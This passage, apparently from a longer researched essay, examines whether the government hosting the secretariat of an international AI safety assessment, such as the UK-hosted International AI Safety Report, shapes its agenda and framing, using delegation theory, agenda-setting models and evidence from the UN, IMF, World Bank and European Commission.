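# Does a National Host Shape the Agenda of an International AI Safety Science Body?

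## What hosting means, and which bodies assess AI risks

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts review existing research for governments. The best-known ones come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2023 governments have set up two for artificial intelligence. Each needs an office to find the scientists, circulate drafts, collect comments and publish on time. A country that houses and pays the office's staff may end up shaping what the assessment covers.

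The *host* of an international body is the government or institution that houses and runs its secretariat, and often pays for it. The *secretariat* is the permanent staff who organize the body's work, recruit contributors, manage drafts and advise the chair. An assessment's *agenda* is the set of topics it covers and the space and prominence it gives each one. *Framing* is how it describes a topic, for example as a matter of safety, security, rights or development. Either can change without the other. A chapter on AI-written propaganda could keep its length and place in the assessment but start describing propaganda as a threat from hostile states instead of a threat to free elections.

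### The two assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the older of the two. In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a report on the most capable AI systems. Britain, the summit's host, commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. The secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Britain committed to providing the secretariat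 until governments agreed on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and that arrangement was still in place for the 2026 edition.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no national host, and UN staff serve as its secretariat. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which provides for 40 members serving in a personal capacity and an annual report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of non-military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the members took up their posts in February 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and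 child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Location, employer, payer, appointer

People who say that a country "hosts" a body often treat four separate things as one. The country where the office stands affects who can easily work there and which officials the staff happen to meet. The institution that employs the staff controls their contracts, promotions and daily instructions. Whoever pays for the body can raise its budget, cut it or tie it to a purpose. Whoever appoints the scientists decides whose judgement goes into its reports.

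One government can hold all four, but it need not. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) treats hosting and the secretariat as separate design choices for the AI summits, and recommends keeping a small core team from one summit to the next while the host country changes. In the AI Safety Report, the four are only partly British. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal institute founded by the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. More than a third of the named secretariat therefore comes from the chair's own institute, which complicates the idea that a British office steers him. Britain chose Bengio as chair, but he chooses the writers, and each participating country nominates its own member of the advisory panel.

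The UN divides these responsibilities more widely. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's scientists and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. UN bodies employ the staff, and the money comes from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Funders can still cause problems for a body without a host. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported links between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies.

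### Where an agenda can move

An assessment passes through a series of decisions before anyone reads it, and at each of them a topic can gain or lose ground.

1. **Mandate.** The founding decision fixes what the body may examine. The General Assembly confined its panel to non-military AI, so neither the co-chairs nor the staff can add a chapter on autonomous weapons. The Bletchley countries asked for a report on capabilities and risks, which left the benefits of AI mostly outside.
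2. **Scoping.** At this stage somebody decides the topics and the outline. The chair has the last word on scope under the rules for the first AI Safety Report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). In the biodiversity body IPBES, member states take part in scoping.
3. **Choice of authors.** Economists will write a different chapter on jobs from the one computer scientists would write. The British rules let the chair appoint the writers, while the secretariat handles recruitment and advises on the mix.
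4. **Drafting.** Writers settle length, order and wording. The secretariat's duties here include advice on making the text "suitable for a policy audience". That sounds like copy-editing, but it bears directly on framing.
5. **Review.** It matters who sees a draft, and in what form their comments reach the authors. The secretariat collates the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Governments have a much stronger hand in the IPCC: they edit the summary line by line, though scientists can veto changes that depart from the evidence, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes.
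6. **Timing.** A publication date is also a cut-off for evidence, which in a field as fast as AI can decide whether a risk looks hypothetical or documented. Each edition of the AI Safety Report so far has come out in time for an AI summit.
7. **Publication.** Title, executive summary, forewords and press release reach many people who never open the chapters. In the 2026 edition, the British minister's foreword looks forward to AI that brings "security, opportunity and growth", while the Indian minister's ties safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

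The chair holds most of the formal power in this sequence. The secretariat is involved in nearly every stage, but as an adviser and administrator. So a host that influences the agenda after the mandate is in place must do it by persuading the chair or shaping what the chair sees. Sources disagree about who wrote the rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) say in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that Britain set the procedures unilaterally, while the UK government says that the chair and the advisory panel agreed them.

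### What would count as host influence

Host influence is a difference in agenda or framing that would disappear if another government housed the secretariat and everything else, including the mandate, the chair, the participating countries and the published research, stayed the same. This definition excludes several things that look like influence.

Agreement between a report and its host's policy does not count as host influence, since both may rest on the same evidence. Nor do the comments that the host's nominee makes as one member of a panel of thirty. Starting the assessment does not count either. Britain's largest effect on the AI Safety Report may well have been to call a summit on the risks of frontier AI and commission a report on them, but it had that effect as the initiator, and the effect would remain if the secretariat moved to another country.

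However, the definition includes influence that does no harm. Pouget and colleagues call the British institute's deep technical knowledge "a significant boon" to the first report. If that knowledge produced a longer and better chapter on cyberattacks than another host could have supported, the host shaped the agenda in a way that helped readers.

Influence can take three forms, which leave very different traces.

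The crudest form of host influence is direct instruction, in which a minister or official tells the chair or staff to add a topic, drop one or soften a sentence. Rules can forbid this, and it tends to leave evidence such as emails and witnesses. Official assurances of independence mostly address this form. The UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team had "full discretion" over the 2026 edition.

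Both assurances could be true and a host could still influence the body through the people it selects. A government doesn't need to issue instructions if it picks a chair who sincerely holds views that suit it, and neither does an office that suggests authors from the research circles it knows best. The evidence for this kind of influence is in the lists of names and affiliations, and in who drew up the shortlist.

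Anticipation is the hardest form of influence to detect. Staff guess what the host would like and act on it before anyone asks. They might place a topic lower in a briefing, pass on one reviewer's objection with more urgency than another's, or leave a name off a list. An employee whose next post depends on the host government has a reason to do this, and may do it without noticing. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a British ministry and lists "to shape global policymaking" on AI among its aims, so the people who manage the drafts work for an organization with its own policy goals. This establishes a motive, but not that staff have acted on it. Because nobody makes a request, there is none to record, and researchers can usually find anticipation only as a pattern across many cases.

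### Rival explanations

A reader could easily mistake the narrower scope of the second AI Safety Report for host influence. In February 2025, the month planning for the report began, Britain renamed its institute and turned it towards crime and national security. The institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The report, published a year later, was limited to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer addressed bias, privacy, copyright or environmental impacts, which the first report had covered.

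The sequence is suggestive, but at least three other explanations fit it.

The narrowing may reflect the chair's own views. Bengio has warned for years about advanced AI escaping human control, and told AFP (2026) that "we're losing control". With these worries and the final say over scope, he might well have concentrated on frontier risks under any host. This explanation still partly involves the host, because Britain picked him in 2023, but that single appointment is quite different from an office influencing each draft.

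The narrow scope may instead reflect the wishes of many governments. Bengio and colleagues say that they narrowed it after "extensive consultation", partly to complement the UN panel, which the General Assembly had already decided to create in September 2024. Governments disagree about scope. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow focus on advanced AI risks to frustrate countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits, possibly including China, France and many poorer states. They expected a broad focus to worry Britain and the United States. Ireland's representative objected that the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative". A report that matches the host's wishes is weaker evidence of the host's influence when many other governments want the same thing than when the host is alone in wanting it.

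The remaining rival explanation for the assessment's agenda is the state of the research. A review of existing studies cannot cover a risk in much depth if few people have studied it, and it will give more room to one where evidence is growing, as it was for AI-assisted cyberattacks before the 2026 edition. But a host government can also influence the research by funding work on its priorities, which adds to the studies the assessment later draws on. The AI Security Institute, for example, runs its own experiments, including a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people.

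The 2026 edition also does not closely match Britain's shift toward crime and national security. It has sections on labour markets and human autonomy, which have little to do with either. The Bletchley countries had also stressed misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity in 2023, before the institute changed its name. The host may still have influenced the edition, but the timing alone cannot establish this.

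### The missing comparison

Researchers could settle whether a host shapes the agenda by comparing the tables of contents of two versions of the same report, produced by the same chair in the same year under different hosts. Nothing close to this has happened. Every edition of the AI Safety Report has had a British secretariat. Pouget and colleagues examined three possible successors in 2024 (the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council), but none of them had taken over by the 2026 edition.

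The UN panel is a poor comparison for the AI Safety Report. Its mandate includes opportunities, its members are selected differently, and the two share a chair. A more serious problem is that their agendas are not independent. Bengio and colleagues deliberately left broader concerns to the UN, so some of the difference between the reports reflects a division of labour.

The remaining evidence comes from substitutes, and the closest is change within Britain itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the institute's mandate in 15 months, so one can compare editions from before and after, although there are very few of them and much else changed in the same period. Other international organizations offer far more cases, enough for statistical studies of how staff nationality, office location and money relate to what an organization does, but most of them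 lend, regulate or deliver aid rather than review science. When a body changes its chair or host country, one can compare its agendas before and after. Climate and biodiversity assessments are the most similar in kind, because single countries have long paid for the small staffs that serve their scientists, but governments approve the summaries of those assessments and not of the AI ones. Surveys instead measure whether governments and the public believe that an assessment is fair, a belief that a host can damage without changing the text.

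## Why a host might steer an assessment, and why it might fail

Political scientists disagree about whether international organizations are controlled by the governments that create them, the most powerful of those governments, or their own staff. They mostly had lenders, peacekeepers and treaty offices in mind, and they wrote little about hosts as such. But each view has implications for how far a host could steer a scientific assessment.

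### Governments and their agents

Delegation theory treats an organization as an agent that works for governments, its principals. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can limit and take back. Agents may put in too little effort (shirking) or move policy towards their own preferences (slippage). Governments guard against both by screening candidates before appointing them, monitoring their work and punishing bad performance.

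A host has better access to all of these tools than any other member. The British institute that employs most of the AI Safety Report's secretariat can use them as part of ordinary staff management. A government on another continent, with one nominee on the advisory panel, would have to spend money and staff time to watch the drafting even half as closely, and it could not discipline anyone. Hawkins and colleagues count monitoring among the costs of delegation. Because hosting makes monitoring very easy for one government while it remains hard for the rest, any drift by staff will probably be towards the host.

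A host's influence depends largely on whether it is a principal, which Hawkins and colleagues define as an actor that can both grant authority and revoke it. They call anyone else who tries to influence an agent a third party. Britain commissioned the AI Safety Report and chose its chair, so it has a fair claim to be a principal. A country that only provides an office building for UN staff is a third party. It can lobby the staff or the governments that instruct them, but it can't change their contracts. Location alone should therefore give a host less influence than employing people would.

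The same theory separates discretion, the leeway a principal deliberately gives an agent, from autonomy, the room the agent has left after the principal's controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. Bengio and colleagues' statement that the 2026 AI Safety Report's writers had "full discretion" describes discretion in this sense, not how much pressure the writers felt.

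Delegation theory also gives reasons to expect a host to fail. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that governments can control international bodies about as well as they control agencies at home, provided they design the arrangement carefully. But the other members of an assessment can also write rules that constrain the host. Sanctions work only on people who need the job, so a British ministry has little leverage over a chair with a university post and an international reputation, or over staff whose salaries come from the chair's own institute.

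### Informal control by the strongest state

The United States controls the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with only 17 per cent of the votes. Stone (2011), in *Controlling Institutions*, explains this with two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. Members ordinarily follow the formal rules. When the leading state cares intensely about a decision, it uses informal channels, and the other members tolerate this because they want to keep that state in the organization. Its power comes from its *outside option*, what it could achieve alone or in another forum. At the IMF, a weak executive board and a strong management preserve an informal channel for the United States.

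Stone therefore expected American influence to show up as exceptions to the IMF's rules, made for borrowers that matter to the United States when they urgently need money. At other times, the staff should follow the rules.

Legitimacy, which Stone defines in terms of voluntary participation, restrains the leading state because every intervention makes the organization less credible to everyone else. The IMF favored American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. By contrast, the UN Security Council declined to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, and Washington sidelined it.

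If a host behaves like Stone's leading state, its influence on an assessment will be rare and concentrated. It might ignore nine chapters and fight over two paragraphs about its intelligence services or its largest technology company. Counting pages per topic would not detect this influence.

However, Stone's theory is about power, and the IMF's host, the United States, is also its strongest member. The AI Safety Report's host and strongest member are different countries, since Britain houses the secretariat but the largest AI companies are American. By Stone's logic, an American threat to withdraw should influence the text more than Britain's paying the staff does. Britain's own alternative to the joint report is modest, because its institute could publish a report alone but few other governments would treat it as theirs.

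Staff can also favour powerful members without any pressure from them. If staff want governments to accept their outlines and dislike being overruled, they will adjust each proposal to suit whichever government could block it, whatever they believe themselves. They may therefore anticipate a host's wishes without sympathising with the host. Staff expertise should weaken this effect, because members who rely on the staff's judgement have less reason to overrule it.

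### Staff with authority of their own

Delegation theory needs an assumption about what the agent wants, and in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) argue that it lacks a good one. Governments create these organizations and write their mission statements, so it is unclear where independent preferences would come from. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Barnett and Finnemore answer that bureaucracies have power because people accept rules and expertise as legitimate, and that they have the most power when they don't seem to be using it. The World Bank, for example, influenced development policy far more than its share of aid money would suggest, because many of the leading experts worked there and it presented its advice as technical.

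Two kinds of power in their account bear directly on an agenda. The first is the power to classify. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee affects who receives protection, and the World Bank's criteria for a "peasant" affected whose knowledge counted in its projects. The second is the power to fix meanings. Officials in several organizations argued that "security" should cover economic and environmental threats to individuals as well as invading armies, and their argument shifted attention away from military establishments.

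AI assessments involve the same kinds of choices. The term "general-purpose AI" excludes a facial recognition system built for a single job, and the term "emerging risks" helped remove privacy from the 2026 report. Once writers and staff settle on such a term, nobody has to defend each omission separately.

If Barnett and Finnemore are right, the staff's profession matters more than which government pays them. They cite studies in which professional norms strongly shaped what an organization pursued, and they report finding no detailed study of an international organization that supported the view of such bodies as passive. On their view, a secretariat full of computer security specialists would lean towards studying cyberattacks whether it sat in London, Nairobi or Geneva.

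But their evidence comes from permanent bodies such as the World Bank, where staff build careers inside the organization. The British institute's staff have no international civil service to be loyal to, so the argument fits them less well than it fits the UN panel's secretariat. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore add that bureaucracies can become obsessed with their own rules and defeat their own purposes, so an odd agenda does not by itself show that the host influenced it.

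*Managers of global change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009) collects case studies of nine international bureaucracies in environmental policy. It distinguishes three kinds of influence: cognitive influence on what people know and how they think about a problem, normative influence on negotiations and the resulting rules, and executive influence on what countries manage to carry out. It attributes the differences between the bureaucracies to the problem each one faced, the rules it worked under and the people in it.

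A secretariat's size was a poor guide to its influence. The tiny secretariat of the ozone treaties played a powerful role, and the staff of the desertification convention kept the concept of "desertification" more prominent than it would otherwise have been. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, by contrast, was in a "straitjacket" because governments in a bitterly contested field would not let it develop its own agenda. That constraint was political, and it loosened after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, widely seen as a disaster, when governments allowed the secretariat a larger role.

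A host would have to work through one of these three factors. It can choose people and sometimes draft rules, but it can't make a problem less contested. Biermann and Siebenhüner's cases suggest that staff have more room to steer when the matter is technical and few ministers are paying attention. Critics tend to fear instead that a host will tilt the topics governments quarrel about most, such as whether AI's benefits deserve equal space, but other governments watch those topics.

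### Answering to science and politics at once

Unlike a lender or a treaty office, a scientific assessment needs scientists to accept it too. A boundary organization works between science and politics. In *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), David Guston gives three criteria for one. It provides things that both sides can use for their own purposes, such as a shared model or a standard forecast. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate. It is also separately accountable to each side.

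Guston argues that this double accountability keeps a body stable. The US Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which adopted a strategy of neutrality because it served both Democrats and Republicans. A secretariat that depends on scientists as well as on its host is in a similar position, because it may lose its authors if it slants a draft to please the ministry. The protection has limits, though. Congress abolished the office in 1995 despite its reputation for neutrality, mainly as a gesture of fiscal discipline.

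Clark Miller, writing in the same report, thinks Guston's idea makes these bodies look weaker than they are. He studied the forum where governments handle scientific questions under the UN climate convention, and described its work as *hybrid management*. Delegates combine technical and value judgements, for example when they decide what counts as a country's emissions. They expose hidden assumptions in scientific claims. They also decide which questions are scientific and which are political, and so who gets to answer them. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* likewise questions how useful the idea of a boundary is for describing global policy.

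A host could shape the agenda without a recorded vote by influencing how staff sort questions. The effect of AI on jobs gets a chapter if staff treat it as a matter for evidence, but it is left out, without anyone formally removing it, if they treat it as a matter for governments. Miller also describes how the climate forum's consensus rule checks this power by letting a single sceptical country stall a decision.

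Hosting can also make other governments trust an assessment less. In the workshop report, William Clark describes studies of the UN ozone negotiations, which suggested that governments presume scientific information to be tainted by the interests of the country that produced it. Guston found a related problem at the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, which the US government funded to forecast droughts and floods for poorer countries. The institute built its central facility in New York before the regional centres in the original plan, so it risked looking like an American institution.

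Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, turned such observations into a three-part test. *Salience* is how relevant the information is to the decisions somebody faces. *Credibility* is whether people find it scientifically sound. *Legitimacy* is whether they think the process was fair and considered their concerns. Each is a judgement by a particular audience, so the same report can be credible in Washington and illegitimate in Delhi. Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must reach a minimum level of all three with several audiences at once, and that doing well on two can't make up for failing on the third. They made a similar case in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

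The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s failed because it lacked salience. Its organizers kept it independent of the politics of the biodiversity convention and put it through painstaking peer review (Cash and Clark, 2001, *From science to policy*). But the convention's governments had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy because participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists took part.

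These qualities are hard to combine because steps that raise one can lower another. Letting ministers help choose the questions makes the answers more useful to them, but it also makes the science look political. Excluding ministers protects credibility, but scientists may then answer questions that nobody in government is asking. Including more countries makes the process fairer, but it may change the framing of the subject so much that the original audience loses interest.

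Safeguards against capture by a funder can make research less relevant and timely, as the Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, shows. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, which distrusted each other's science, each paid half of its budget of about $6 million, and an independent board kept both at a distance. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences judged the institute's research to be of high quality but short on relevance and timeliness, and advised it to relax its insistence on balanced funding.

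A host with a strong technical institute faces the reverse trade-off. Its experts add credibility and know what ministers need, but their closeness to ministers reduces the assessment's legitimacy abroad. The climate prediction institute struggled as a foreign entity in southern Africa, while a forecasting centre for the US-affiliated Pacific islands did well by involving local water managers and farmers from the start. A host that pushes its priorities too hard could get them into the report but lose readers, so it has a selfish reason to hold back if it foresees this. The trade-off isn't always so harsh. Cash and colleagues point out that adding scientists from developing countries can improve credibility, relevance and legitimacy together.

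### What control of the proposal is worth

A simple model shows how much a host could gain from one of its tools, the right to propose the outline. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed the model in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* to explain public budgets. In the model, an official proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget applies.

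To apply it to an assessment, we can place every possible scope on a line. Zero is the mix of topics that the median government wants, meaning the government with as many others on one side of it as on the other. Scopes above zero give more space to the host's priorities, such as security threats, and scopes below zero give less. The host's ideal scope is 3. Each government prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. Only the host may propose a scope. The other governments vote yes or no, and they vote yes if they are indifferent. Under these assumptions, the host can pass anything the median government accepts.

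Suppose the fallback is 4, perhaps a rival report by a single great power with an even stronger security focus than the host wants. That would leave the median government 4 steps from its ideal, so it would accept any scope from −4 to 4. The host proposes 3, its own favourite, and the median government votes for it, despite disliking that scope, because the fallback is worse.

Now suppose the fallback is 1, perhaps because last year's outline stands if members can't agree on a new one. The median government accepts only proposals from −1 to 1. The best the host can get is 1, the same as the fallback, so it gains nothing from controlling the proposal.

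If members can freely amend the host's proposal, someone will move to replace it with 0, which a majority prefers to any other point on the line. The outcome is then 0 regardless of the fallback.

| Fallback | Scopes the median government accepts | Result with a yes-or-no vote | Result with free amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 to 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 0 |
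| 0 | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

In general, the result of a yes-or-no vote is the host's ideal or the distance of the fallback from zero, whichever is smaller. In the third row of the table, the fallback neglects security, and the host can move the outline just as far in the other direction because the median government finds 2 no worse than −2. A host has the most influence when the alternative to its proposal is bad and the proposal is hard to amend.

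School budgets in Oregon provide evidence for the part about fallbacks. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back to very low spending or none at all. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening a collapse.

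Voters' uncertainty can make the proposer stronger. Lupia (1992) identified conditions under which voters who are at all unsure what a proposal would do must choose between the status quo and the proposer's favourite. With a fallback of 1, the host would then propose 3 and hope it is accepted, instead of settling for 1. Governments without AI specialists may be in the same position as these voters when they receive a technical outline.

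The other extension lets the host propose repeatedly, each time starting from whatever passed last. In a 90-page example, three members each start with 30 pages for their favourite topic, and the host's topic has none. The host first proposes 31, 31 and 0 pages for the members' topics and 28 for its own. Two members gain a page and vote yes. It then proposes 0, 32 and 1, which leaves 57 for itself, and two members again gain. A third proposal of 1, 0 and 2 gives the host 87 pages. These members consider only the current vote, but foresight alone wouldn't protect them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, prove that a proposer gets its favourite outcome even when voters foresee the whole sequence, whatever the initial fallback. Their result needs a rich set of options, such as dividing pages among many topics. It doesn't hold when the options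 lie on a single line, where no majority would move away from 0.

### Where the model fits scientific reports badly

The biggest mismatch with the model is that an assessment may have no vote on its scope. The chair of the AI Safety Report makes the final decision, so members can't force an amendment and the host can't force a proposal. Climate reports fit the model better because governments must approve their summaries.

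The argument about the fallback still applies in a different form. Because no successor office is ready, the possibility of Britain withdrawing its staff strengthens its bargaining position with the chair, even if nobody mentions it. But withdrawing early would break Britain's promise to stay until a successor is found, and damage a project it started.

A host also has less freedom than an official in a budget vote, who can name any sum. A host that wanted 60 pages on a risk with four published studies would struggle to find scientists willing to sign them.

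A deeper problem is that the model treats the numbers 0 and 3 as fixed. If Barnett and Finnemore are right about categories, staff can change what governments want. A host whose vocabulary moved the median government from 0 to 2 would gain more than it could from most proposals. A researcher looking for a gap between the report and what members want would also find none.

### What to look for

The theories lead to different expectations, and researchers can check at least some of them against the record of other organizations:

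1. If a body changes host but keeps its staff and chair, delegation theory implies that its agenda will drift towards the new host's priorities. Barnett and Finnemore's account implies that it will barely move.
2. Governments that employ the staff should have more influence than governments that only provide the building.
3. If Stone is right, interventions should cluster on a few high-stakes passages, and should come from the most powerful member more often than from the host.
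4. Host influence should be larger on technical topics that few governments follow than on topics they openly dispute.
5. It should shrink when an earlier outline stands as the fallback, or when members gain the right to amend.
6. Visible ties to one government should reduce trust among distant governments, even where the text shows no tilt.

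## Statistical studies of staff, location and money

The AI Safety Report has had two full editions, far too few for statistical analysis. The World Bank has made hundreds of comparable loans, and the European Commission has proposed hundreds of laws. Most of the statistical evidence on whether governments steer international organizations therefore comes from lenders and the European Union. It concerns what a host can supply, such as staff, premises and money. Very little of it isolates the effect of hosting, because a host is often also a leading funder or a great power.

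### Who gets the senior posts

Each year the UN Yearbook lists who holds about 80 of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat. Between 1947 and 2007, the countries with the most posts for their population were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had about 0.1 per cent of the world's people and 4.3 per cent of the posts, while China averaged 1 per cent of the posts. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 41 per cent of these posts in 1965 and 45 per cent in 2005, although their share of the world's population fell from 18 to 13 per cent.

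Countries' UN dues, which are almost proportional to their GDP, account for about 70 per cent of the variation in their shares of senior posts, while population accounts for only 11 per cent. Diplomatic effort also matters. When a country's share of the world's embassies rises by one percentage point, its share of senior posts tends to rise by 0.6 to 0.7 of a point.

In the UN's early years, citizens of its host country, the United States, held over 30 per cent of the senior posts, partly because the organization found it hard to recruit people from outside North America to work in New York. The American share then fell until about 1980, though the headquarters stayed in New York, so location can't explain the decline. Location may not fully explain the high initial share either. The UN went to New York because the United States was the dominant power after the war, and a dominant power would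 probably have won many posts wherever the offices were.

Counting officials by nationality doesn't show how they acted in their posts. Researchers can get closer by weighting each official by how often their home country votes with the United States in the General Assembly. By this measure, the average senior official since about 1980 has come from a country that opposes the United States more often than it agrees, yet the Secretariat remains closer to the American position than the world's population as a whole. Most of the posts that Americans lost went to countries that had been American allies in 1950 but later grew less aligned with the United States. The measure assumes that a Swedish official, for example, behaves as Sweden votes, which may be quite wrong for a career civil servant.

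Formal rules only partly restrain the competition for posts. The General Assembly has declared that, as a general rule, no official should succeed someone from the same country in a senior post, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. But UN officials interviewed for *Behind closed doors* (2024) said governments get around such rules informally by using their financial contributions as leverage, cultivating social networks, and grooming candidates through particular schools and institutions. Interviews can't establish how often these methods succeed.

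Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's share of the staff also rose when one of its nationals headed the agency. Similarly, some of the AI Safety Report's staff come from Mila, its chair's institute. If staff influence the agenda, some of that influence may come through the chair's connections rather than the host's.

Organizations have their own reasons to want staff from many countries, since people who know a country well often have undocumented information about it. Roberts (2025), in *Geographic Representation and Information Capacity in International Organizations*, tested this in the European Commission department that forecasts member states' economies. The department's forecasts for a country became more accurate when it had more staff from there.

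This suggests that a host could influence an assessment without anyone intending it. A mostly British secretariat will probably know British laboratories and regulators best, and may find it easier to locate good evidence about them. However, nobody can check whether a report gave too much space to cyberattacks in the way they can check an economic forecast against the outcome.

### What officials do with a post

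The best-documented test of whether officials favour their home countries involves European commissioners. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. But Kleine (2013), in *Trading Control*, argues that member states have built "national chiefdoms" inside the Commission, meaning divisions that unofficially belong to one country.

Each commissioner has a personal office called a cabinet, which for decades consisted mainly of people from the commissioner's own country. Cabinets grew from an average of four members in the late 1960s to fourteen by the mid-1970s. They told national governments what the Commission was drafting and passed objections back. At an internal meeting in the late 1960s, the German economics ministry noted that other countries made better use of "their" commissioners and urged Germany to catch up. In 1999 the Commission's president, Romano Prodi,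 required at least three nationalities in every cabinet and no more than six senior members. Commissioners then took on personal advisers who didn't officially count, and by a generous estimate most cabinets still had at least 17 people.

Statistical evidence also links commissioners' nationality to EU policy and spending. Kleine cites Robert Thomson's analysis of 70 legislative proposals that the Commission introduced between 1996 and 2000. It found that the responsible commissioner's nationality shifted the Commission's position towards that of their home country and away from those of other member states. Countries have also tended to receive a larger share of EU money while one of their nationals was commissioner for agriculture. The main weakness of both comparisons is that governments compete for the portfolios they care about most. A country with many farmers will try hard to get the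 agriculture job, but it will also lobby hard for farm money whoever holds that job.

Kleine thinks other governments accept this because it protects the bargains they make with one another. Disagreement among governments can make an organization easier to control, in Kleine's view, because governments can trade, although delegation theorists usually expect it to make control harder. Suppose one government wants the Commission to go easy on its state-owned companies and another cares mainly about consumer protection. Each can support the other, but a new government might take its half of the bargain and then break its word. If each country informally controls the division it cares about, neither can easily cheat, because the other can block a change of policy from inside.

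This argument predicts that the countries in charge of a division will have unusually strong views about its work, and Arndt Wonka's research on commissioners appointed since 1958 broadly supports it. Germany and Britain, which paid more into the EU than they received, dominated the budget division, and countries bordering prospective members led the enlargement division. But these countries may simply have had more expertise in those areas. Kleine replies that governments preferred prominent politicians, usually from the governing party, to technical experts. That weakens the expertise explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a politician can hire experts.

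Kleine's evidence is a case study of one organization whose members can trade across an exceptionally wide range of policies. An assessment on a single subject gives its members much less to trade. They could still trade between organizations, for example if a government accepted British leadership on AI safety because it wanted to host a different technology body. Such a bargain would make members slower to object to a host's influence, and the assessment's own files would contain little evidence of it.

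Commissioners are at least paid by the EU. Under a *secondment*, a government or institution lends an employee to an international body and usually keeps paying the salary. The body gets expertise it could not otherwise afford. But the employee expects to go home, and so has a reason to anticipate the wishes of the lender, who will decide on the next promotion. Secondment also favours rich countries. In the UN's early years, many governments invited to recommend candidates for senior posts declined because they had no qualified officials to spare, and a secondment usually requires the lender to pay the salary as well.

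The Soviet Union was an extreme case of a state controlling its nationals at the UN. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee claimed that the 800 Soviet staff assigned to the UN reported directly to Soviet missions, and that about a quarter of those in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The claim came from a rival government, and few modern secondees are comparable to intelligence officers. But the case shows that formal status as an international civil servant can mean little when someone else controls the person's career, and the British staff of the AI Safety Report's secretariat lack even that status.

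The usual effect of secondment is hard to measure because governments lend people to bodies whose work they already care about. If a body with many secondees shares its lenders' priorities, those shared priorities may be the reason for the secondments rather than the result.

### Loans that suit Washington

The closest statistical evidence of anticipation, in which staff act on a government's wishes before anyone asks, comes from the World Bank. The Bank sometimes lends for a country's general budget on condition that the government first carries out certain reforms. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2020) examined 595 of these loans made between 2005 and 2018. They counted the conditions on each loan and the policy areas covered. They compared each borrower with itself over time to see whether its terms eased after voting more closely than usual with the United States on important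 UN resolutions.

Loan terms eased only modestly as borrowers moved closer to the American voting position. When a borrower moved away from that position by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its next loan carried about 5 per cent more conditions, and they covered about 10 per cent more policy areas. The difference between the closest and the most distant voting positions was about 30 per cent in conditions and 60 per cent in policy areas. On a loan with eight conditions, which was typical after 2012, 5 per cent is less than half a condition and 30 per cent is two or three.

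The conditions also differed in kind. Those for countries that voted with the United States more often used words such as "published" and "management", while those for other countries centred on "law" and "budget". A borrower can publish a plan without much political trouble, but it may have to fight in parliament to pass a law.

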